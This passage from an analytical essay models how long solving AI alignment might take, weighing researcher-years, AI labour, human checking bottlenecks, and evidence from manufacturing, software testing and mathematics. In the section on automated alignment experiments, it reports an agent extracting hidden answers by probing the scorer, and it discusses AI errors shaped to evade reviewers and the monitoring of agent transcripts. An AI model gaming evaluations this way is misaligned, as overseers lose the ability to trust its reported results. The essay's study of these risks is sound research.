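With λ at 0.75, a relevant share that shrinks by 4% a year and researcher-years that gain 5% in value, the median wait is 4.3 years, close to the original 3.6. With λ at 0.4, a share that shrinks by 5% a year and no gain in value, the median wait is 12 years. Both sets of values are plausible, so the plain count of researcher-years could be nearly right or too optimistic by a factor of three, even before considering how hard alignment is.

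### Growth as a response to progress

The trial model takes staffing as given and uses it to calculate the probability of a solution. But people also choose fields according to how well the research is going. Students prefer problems they can publish on, and funders give more to programmes that show results. Rapid growth is therefore itself evidence that a field has been making progress, apart from the work the new people will do.

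The strength of that evidence depends on why people joined. The forecaster with a prior median of 100,000 person-years gives alignment a 13% chance of being solved within five years. If the recent growth was twice as likely with a solution that close as without one, the chance rises to 23%. If growth was equally likely either way, the chance stays at 13%. If people join mostly because the problem looks worse than they had thought, growth could be half as likely when a solution is near, and the chance would fall to 7%.

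For alignment, the last two possibilities deserve more weight than in most fields. Many people took up the subject because they were worried about AI systems becoming more powerful. They would have been worried whether or not alignment research was succeeding, so the growth in their numbers doesn't show that it was. Growth that follows a particular research advance, such as a new method that several groups quickly adopt, is better evidence of progress.

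The same feedback makes λ harder to estimate. Erdil and colleagues warn that effort may depend on how promising an area looks, which could make their Stockfish estimate too high or too low. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort, but they couldn't find a suitable one for Stockfish.

Feedback also affects the staffing projection. The forecasts assume that the field keeps growing at 21% however long it fails, but a field that disappoints its funders for a decade may stop growing. With a prior median of 100,000 person-years, ending growth after ten years of failure raises the median time to a solution only from 13 years to 14. The delay is much longer if alignment is hard, and the time until a solution is 90% likely rises from 24 years to 83.

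## Counting research done by AI systems

Until now, a researcher-year has meant a year of one person's work, and the field could add more only as fast as it could hire and train people. AI systems loosen that limit. If they did ten times as much alignment research as people do now, they would add 19,000 person-years a year to the present 1,900, and the field would match its 10,000 person-years of past work in about six months. Under the plain absolute count, the chance of a solution would be 50% by then and 68% within the first year.

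If every running AI agent counts as a worker, this has nearly happened. According to *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026), more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once inside Anthropic in August 2026, and 6% to 12% of the company's computing went to safety. If the same share of its agents worked on safety, day and night, they would do the equivalent of 7,900 to 15,800 work-years of 2,000 hours every year. That would be four to eight times the output of everyone in the field.

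The six-month figure is not a usable forecast, because the rule uses the failure of 10,000 human person-years to estimate the chance that one more would succeed, then applies that estimate to AI work, which is of a different kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI person-year is equally likely to be worth as much as a human one or nothing. A year without a solution has a 32% probability if AI work counts fully and an 84% probability if it is worthless, so such a year would shift the odds to 2.6 to 1 that AI work is worthless. A forecaster who assumed that AI and human person-years were equal would conclude instead that alignment was three times as hard as it had seemed. Person-years are therefore not a usable measure of AI research, at least until there is some evidence of what an AI person-year is worth.

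### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence concerns research on making AI more capable. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents. Claude studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

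That 26% doesn't convert directly into researcher-years. If staff had spread their time evenly over all tasks and AI took over 26% of them completely, the same people could finish at most 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as much work. But companies also start doing things that weren't worth doing before. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure.

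Measuring the pace of progress avoids that problem. The non-profit evaluator METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

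Doubling the pace of AI progress may take much more than doubling research labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers did their work about five times as fast. In that case, counting labour would overstate the gain by a factor of 2.5.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from running the experiments. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test only described experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them on a single processor with a budget of 40 hours. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time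 as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, a 16-fold increase per year. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, an increase of 77% per year. A forecaster who adjusts AI labour for quality could therefore get very different growth rates from the same runs, depending on which measure they use.

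The tasks also favour AI, because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this isn't evidence that people would have been more original on the same tasks.

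Faster capabilities research lowers the chance of solving alignment in time if alignment research doesn't keep up. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace. With a prior median of 100,000 person-years and 21% growth in staff, the chance of solving alignment by then is 34%. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research alone, the deadline moves to five years and the chance falls to 13%. If it also doubles the output of alignment researchers, the chance is still only 22%, because the field has five fewer years to hire. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

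Nobody has published a measurement like METR's for alignment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

### Experiments in which AI did alignment research

Researchers have tested AI systems directly on individual alignment problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

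Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test. One agent worked out hidden answers by changing its guesses one at a time and watching the score. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but when the researchers tried another top method on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

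Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each failure, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score without a significant loss of general ability. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

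For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

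In another test, closer to real alignment work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap on automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive for 60 hours of work, but it covers only the ten failures the audits were built to find.

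AI does less well at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals and scored their choices against the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched those preferences 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper puts human experts' accuracy at 77%.

### Four ways to count the work

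The retraining experiment shows how much the unit matters. Its ten searches used at most 2,400 agent-hours.

| What is counted | What the experiment amounts to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work replaced | about 1.2 researcher-years, if an agent-hour replaces a researcher-hour | people have to guess how long they would have taken |
| Tasks completed | 1,601 proposed methods | most are variations on a few ideas |
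| Compute spent | up to $9,600 in model fees, the price of 64 researcher-hours | prices change, and spending doesn't measure quality |
| Checked results | 10 methods, if a hidden benchmark is a sufficient check | many important results have no such test |

The one-for-one exchange rate in the top row has some support. Five agents worked for 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, and the roughly four human ideas they had to beat on each failure took up to 34 researcher-hours. But this comparison covers only devising methods for problems that already had benchmarks. Asking staff how much time AI saves them is not a good substitute. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

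Counting tasks is the most obviously flawed measure. In one experiment, agents wrote a short paper for each of the 1,601 methods, more than the 1,329 safety papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2025. But 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy followed the same basic approach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks lines of code changed, experiments run, and agent use relative to labour costs. These measures help track activity inside a company, but all of them can rise without any progress on alignment.

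Counting checked results is the closest fit for an elapsed-time prior, since a result that holds up means much the same whoever produced it. But this standard can be harsh. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard expected of an employee. Under a strict count they would get no credit, even if a flawed draft saves someone a day. For alignment, the larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a sufficient check, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

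### When human checking sets the pace

Suppose a share *c* of the work in any finished piece of research is checking that only people can do, while either people or AI can do the rest. With *H* person-years of human labour and *A* of AI labour a year, the amount of finished research is

*E* = min(*H* + *A*, *H*/*c*).

The total labour available from people (*H*) and AI systems (*A*) is *H* + *A*. If the people did nothing but check research, they could check at most *H*/*c*, where *c* is the human labour needed to check one unit of research. The smaller of these two amounts determines the pace of research.

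The table keeps human labour at 1,900 person-years a year and past work at 10,000 person-years. Each cell gives the finished research per year, followed by the median wait, assuming a prior median of 100,000 person-years.

| AI labour | No human checking needed | Checking is 20% of the work | Checking is 50% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900, 58 years | 1,900, 58 years | 1,900, 58 years |
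| Equal to human labour | 3,800, 29 years | 3,800, 29 years | 3,800, 29 years |
| 10 times human labour | 20,900, 5.3 years | 9,500, 12 years | 3,800, 29 years |
| 100 times human labour | 191,900, 7 months | 9,500, 12 years | 3,800, 29 years |

If people must do the checking, and checking is 20% of the work, adding AI labour stops helping once there is four times as much of it as human labour. Going from ten times to a hundred times would not shorten the 12-year wait, but doubling the number of people who can check would cut it to 6 years.

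AI still helps a great deal in this model, but mostly through a one-time jump in finished research. With abundant AI labour, checking at 20% and human staff growing by 21% a year, the median wait is about six years, compared with 13 without AI. After the jump, finished research grows only as fast as the number of checkers.

Assuming fixed proportions gives the lowest ceiling on output. The ceiling is higher if extra AI work can partly make up for less checking, for example by repeating an experiment in several ways. Tadepalli's formula for experts and beginners can describe this, with AI in place of the beginners. With his value of 0.61 for substitution between tasks, unlimited AI could multiply output up to 62-fold when checking is 20% of the work, compared with fivefold under fixed proportions. When checking is half the work, the limit is sixfold instead of twofold. Nobody has measured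 that value for alignment research, so we can't tell from the model how much checking would limit output.

Monitoring figures suggest that companies already have people check very little of their agents' work. Automated systems at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further examination, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person, according to IT之家. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than mistakes in research, but a company that tried to have people read all its agents' research would face the same shortage of reviewers.

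### The case for a much shorter wait

One reason for hope is that checking AI systems' research can take people little time. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising their own. Where a benchmark or a proof checker can test the result, as in much of AI's recent work in mathematics, people may have little to do. If automation reduced the human checking needed from 20% of the work to 2%, today's staff could support 95,000 person-years of finished research a year. The median wait would be 14 months, given enough AI labour.

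AI work is also inexpensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that a data centre full of near-genius AGI, if it were aligned well enough to trust, could contribute millions of person-years of work within a few years. That could be enough to solve even a problem that needs as much work as the Apollo program.

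Some of this work could ease the bottleneck. If agents found a general way for weak supervisors to train stronger models, researchers could use it to train AI for tasks that nobody can score automatically. Wen and colleagues think that such a method would allow much broader research, and that the main constraint is already shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

### The case that AI adds correlated, hard-to-check attempts

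In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that success on scored problems will carry over to unscored ones. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model and measure whether it improved. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they run substitute tests and judge how much the results mean. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and people may be systematically bad at it.

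AI systems could make the resulting errors harder to find, even without intending to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The agents also share a model and training data, so a thousand of them can make the same mistake. Later experiments would expose it in most sciences, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, a company might deploy a misaligned system first.

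The experiments showed signs of both problems. Wen and colleagues predicted none of the ways their agents would cheat. The agents also soon converged on a few ideas unless each was assigned a different direction. This convergence duplicates work. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, eleven times as much labour would produce only 3.3 times as much useful research.

Shared mistakes are worse than duplication because more labour can't overcome them. If every agent relies on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being wrong, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 40%. If AI supplied a hundred times the present human labour, the plain absolute count would instead put the chance of success at 95% within a year.

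More attempts also mean more false solutions. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 truly solves alignment, and reviewers always recognise it but accept one in 1,000 failures. They would then accept about 100 false solutions for every real one. With ten times as many agents, reviewers would accept their first solution sooner, but it would still have a 99% chance of being false. If they accepted only one failure in a million, that chance would fall to 9%.

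The experiments justify counting AI labour on problems that have trustworthy automatic tests, provided its value is estimated from results rather than hours. For the rest of alignment, the number of results that people can check is a safer measure of effort than the number of agents running. The relative size of these two groups of problems matters more to the forecast than whether AI supplies ten or a hundred times the human workforce, and none of these experiments measured it.

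## Whether effort has predicted progress better than calendar time in other fields

Nobody can score a forecast of when alignment will be solved until someone solves it. In some other fields, results arrive often enough to compare forecasts based on effort with forecasts based on time. The largest comparisons use the prices of manufactured goods.

### Prices and cumulative production

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled, a pattern economists call Wright's law. The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. If we use cumulative production as a measure of effort, Wright's law resembles the proportional effort count and Moore's law resembles the calendar count. Neither resembles the absolute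 count, since under Wright's law the thousandth unit lowers the cost far less than the tenth.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data available up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what later happened. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was nearly as good and did worse mainly on long forecasts. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the two laws.

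The laws perform similarly because production nearly always grew exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−*μt*) while cumulative production *x* grows as e^(*rt*). Then *t* = ln(*x*)/*r*, and substituting this gives a cost of *x*^(−*μ*/*r*), which is Wright's law. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For the same reason, the proportional and calendar counts agree in a steadily growing research field. Another twenty years of steady growth in alignment research would therefore provide little evidence about which count is right. A hiring freeze or a sudden boom would provide more.

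A cumulative total partly smooths out even booms and freezes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximate formula for this smoothing. If a field's staff grew by 21% a year on average, but the rate varied by 20 percentage points from year to year, the growth rate of its cumulative effort would vary by only about six points.

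They also repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, fitting each law to five years of data at a time, and Wright's law was again only slightly better. It didn't reliably do better when production swung widely. Cumulative production explained yearly changes in the cost of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, better than a time trend did (the unexplained part had a standard deviation of 0.075 against 0.099). But it did worse than the time trend for laser diodes (0.227 against 0.202), whose output grew even more erratically.

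The small lead for Wright's law probably overstates how useful effort is to a forecaster. Lafond and his co-authors tested the law using the true future production figures, which nobody has when making a forecast. A forecaster who uses research effort has to project staffing, and errors in that projection could easily cancel such a small advantage.

### Factories in wartime

During the Second World War, American arms production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production no longer rose in step with calendar time. Battlefield needs drove most of the demand. This also avoids a problem with the peacetime data, where falling prices may lead people to buy more and so cause the growth in production rather than result from it.

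Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling after the peak, roughly in line with the rise in the total number built.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected three sets of such records and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with time alone.

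| Data | Coverage | Share of the cost decline explained by time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 monthly series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 33% |
| Cost per unit | More than 500 military products | 60% |
| Contract prices | Indices for branches of the War Department | 54% |

Accumulated experience explains the rest, so the two mattered about equally. This is the best evidence that effort has an effect of its own. The evidence is weaker for contract prices than for labour, because the effect of experience on prices disappears when each branch has its own time trend. The data are too sparse, though, to rule out an effect on prices. Individual factories also differed. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving when the plant cut production.

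The even split suggests a compromise for alignment, in which half of the trials come from the passage of time and half from percentage increases in effort. Under the earlier assumptions of 25 years and 10,000 person-years of past work, the median wait is then 33 years if the field grows by 21% a year and 44 years if its staffing freezes. Under the proportional count alone, the same freeze raised the median from 48 years to 52,000. A small contribution from calendar time is enough to prevent such an extreme increase.

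But these factories made the same product repeatedly, and their managers could see the cost of every unit. The figures measure how quickly people improve at something they can already do.

### More researchers and the same rate of progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divides the growth rate of an output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers trying to raise it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

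The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. Over that time, the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

If every researcher-year had kept the same chance of producing the next doubling, 18 times the effort would have brought a doubling every six weeks. These findings are therefore strong evidence against the absolute count over a long series of improvements. They fit the proportional count and the Jones model behind it. For chips, each 1% of extra cumulative research went with about 5% more transistors. The calendar count fits just as well, since it predicts one doubling every two years. The industry also planned its research around that schedule and may have hired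 as many people as it needed to meet it.

How output is measured matters as much as how effort is counted. A chip in 2014 held roughly three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors as before. Research productivity therefore rose enormously if output is measured in transistors, but fell sharply if it is measured in doublings. Bloom and colleagues have good reason to use percentages, because economic growth is a percentage, but alignment has no comparable basis for choosing a measure.

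The evidence from chips also applies much less to alignment if the solution is a single idea. Each doubling of chip density was a new and harder task, whereas a single unsolved problem, such as a mathematical conjecture, stays equally hard however many people fail to solve it.

### Testing software by the hour

Software engineers had more success replacing calendar time with a measure of effort in the 1970s. Early models of software reliability used the number of failures testers found per day or week. John Musa's *A theory of software reliability and its application* (1975) instead measured testing in execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. A fault can cause a failure only while the program runs, so testers learn nothing about the software over a weekend when the computers are off.

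In the simplest version of Musa's model, a program begins with *ν* faults, and each has the same chance *φ* of causing a failure in an hour of execution. Testers repair faults as they find them. After *τ* hours they will have found, on average,

*ν*(1 − e^(−*φτ*)).

Suppose a program has 100 faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure per hour of running, and testers fix each fault once it causes a failure. If they run the program for one hour a day, failures decline slowly to about 0.7 a day after a month. If they then run it for 20 hours a day, they find 13 failures on the first day. Measured per calendar day, the program seems to have suddenly become much worse, although its failure rate per hour of execution has fallen throughout.

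Managers still need a delivery date, so Musa's method ends by converting execution time back into calendar time. The conversion depends on which resource is scarcest at that stage, which may be testers, programmers to fix bugs, or computers. Forecasts of alignment progress in researcher-years also need to be converted into calendar time.

Execution time works well partly because machines record it exactly and a program under test fails dozens or hundreds of times, so engineers can estimate the failure rate and update the estimate every week. An elapsed-time prior for alignment has to rely on a count of successes that is still zero.

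Even under these conditions, equal amounts of effort don't always test a program equally well. Musa's model assumes that testers use the program much as its customers will. *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates Obtained Using Time-Domain Models* presents experiments in which the testing method changed the model's reliability estimates. An hour spent on unusual inputs can expose faults that a hundred hours of routine use would miss. If the kind of work matters this much when effort is measured in processor time, it should matter at least as much when effort is measured in researcher-years.

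### Conjectures and the calendar

Mathematical conjectures resemble alignment more closely, since people work on one for years without knowing how much work remains. But nobody has recorded how much effort went into each conjecture. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, listed how hard people had already tried as one reason earlier AI results were difficult to interpret. Tests on conjectures have therefore mostly examined whether calendar time predicts progress.

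AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gathered notable conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The proportion still open falls exponentially with age, with a half-life of about 100 years. This implies a constant yearly chance of resolution, about 0.7%. The time-invariant rule predicts that the yearly chance falls with age, from 4.8% for a 20-year-old conjecture to 0.5% for a 200-year-old one. Part of the difference may arise because conjectures proved within a year seldom become famous enough for a Wikipedia page, so the list may leave out early successes that the rule predicts.

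An absolute count of effort correctly predicts a constant rate in a growing field, but it sets that rate equal to the growth rate of cumulative effort. That is too high here, because the total amount of mathematical research has grown much faster than 0.7% a year. Either most of the additional mathematicians worked on other problems, or their work on these problems was less productive than their predecessors'.

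In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a public test of Laplace's rule. He listed 206 open conjectures and the year each was proposed, counted each year as one trial, and simulated how many would be resolved. The last column below shows the number expected if AI Impacts' 100-year half-life is right.

| Years from late 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Half-life of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 4 |
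| 5 | 11 to 24 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 14 |

The two methods disagree by more than a factor of two, so even the three-year result would be useful. It was due in November 2025, but Sempere does not seem to have published it. The five-year result will be harder to interpret, because AI systems began solving famous problems in large numbers in 2026. If AI systems and people together have settled one in seven of the 206 problems by November 2027, the total will exceed 27, the top of Sempere's 98% range.

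A reader had warned Sempere that the conjectures weren't independent, which made the test closer to one observation than to 206. The reader turned out to be right. In 2026, a single advance in AI changed the odds for almost every conjecture at once, which Sempere's ranges don't account for.

### The surge of 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) shows the size of the change most clearly. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The average over those 34 years was less than half a problem every six months.

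The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the problems solved in 2026. It had been open for 167 years, so under the time-invariant rule it had a 0.6% chance of being proved in the next year. One such solution would be weak evidence against the rule, but 32 are far too many to attribute to chance.

Counting the work of human mathematicians would have done no better, since their number hardly changed. Forecasters who also counted AI's work would have had to predict a very large increase in effort. Under the time-invariant rule, 32% of a group of problems get solved when the cumulative effort on them rises by 47%. For the most famous problems in mathematics, AI systems would have had to do almost half as much work in six months as people had done in all the years before.

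OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 allows a rough check because it came with figures for both attempts and work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. The average result took three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's professional tier.

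If an hour of AI work counts as an hour of human work, the time-invariant rule predicts a 6% success rate only when people had already spent about 48 hours on a typical problem. They had surely spent far more, so counting effort this way would have predicted many fewer solutions.

A different conversion between AI and human effort can make it fit. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Someone talking at 150 words a minute would need about 80 to 1,700 hours to say that much. On this measure, the success rate fits if people had put between eight months and 13 years of full-time work into each problem, which is believable for the less famous ones. But a forecaster in 2025 would have had no reason to prefer words to hours, so choosing between them after seeing the results is curve-fitting.

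### More attempts or better ones

Attempts on open mathematics problems certainly became more common. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September 2026 that even a rumour of someone working on a problem could now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Attempts had also become cheap. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. According to the company's statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison read the figure as $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

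That missing number matters because a company that tries enough problems will solve a few even with a weak model. The October release included it, and the 6% success rate is much too high to explain that way. People had failed to solve these problems for years, and the model spent a few hours on each. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt. If they had come from a large group of agents searching in parallel, that would have been stronger evidence that sheer quantity explained them.

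The types of results support the same conclusion. Mass searching should work best for counterexamples, since a single case is enough to settle the problem, yet only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. djbinder finds that counterexamples are a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

In mid-2024, AI models still had trouble with high-school mathematics, and running them a thousand times as often would not have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The better explanation for the surge is that each attempt became far more likely to succeed, so people found it worthwhile to make many more.

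The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which remain open. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 of them from open to solved after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that were already published. The site had also reclassified 111 problems between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of those had been solved years before. Anyone who used the site's totals to estimate how much progress research effort produces would therefore have counted old solutions as new ones.

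Testing each new model on problems of known difficulty would have helped a forecaster anticipate the 2026 results more than adding up years or researcher-years. Mathematicians could run such tests because they can recognise a correct proof, and for 42% of OpenAI's results a computer has checked the whole argument. AI labour in alignment is harder to track this way because only some of the field's problems have answers that anyone can check.
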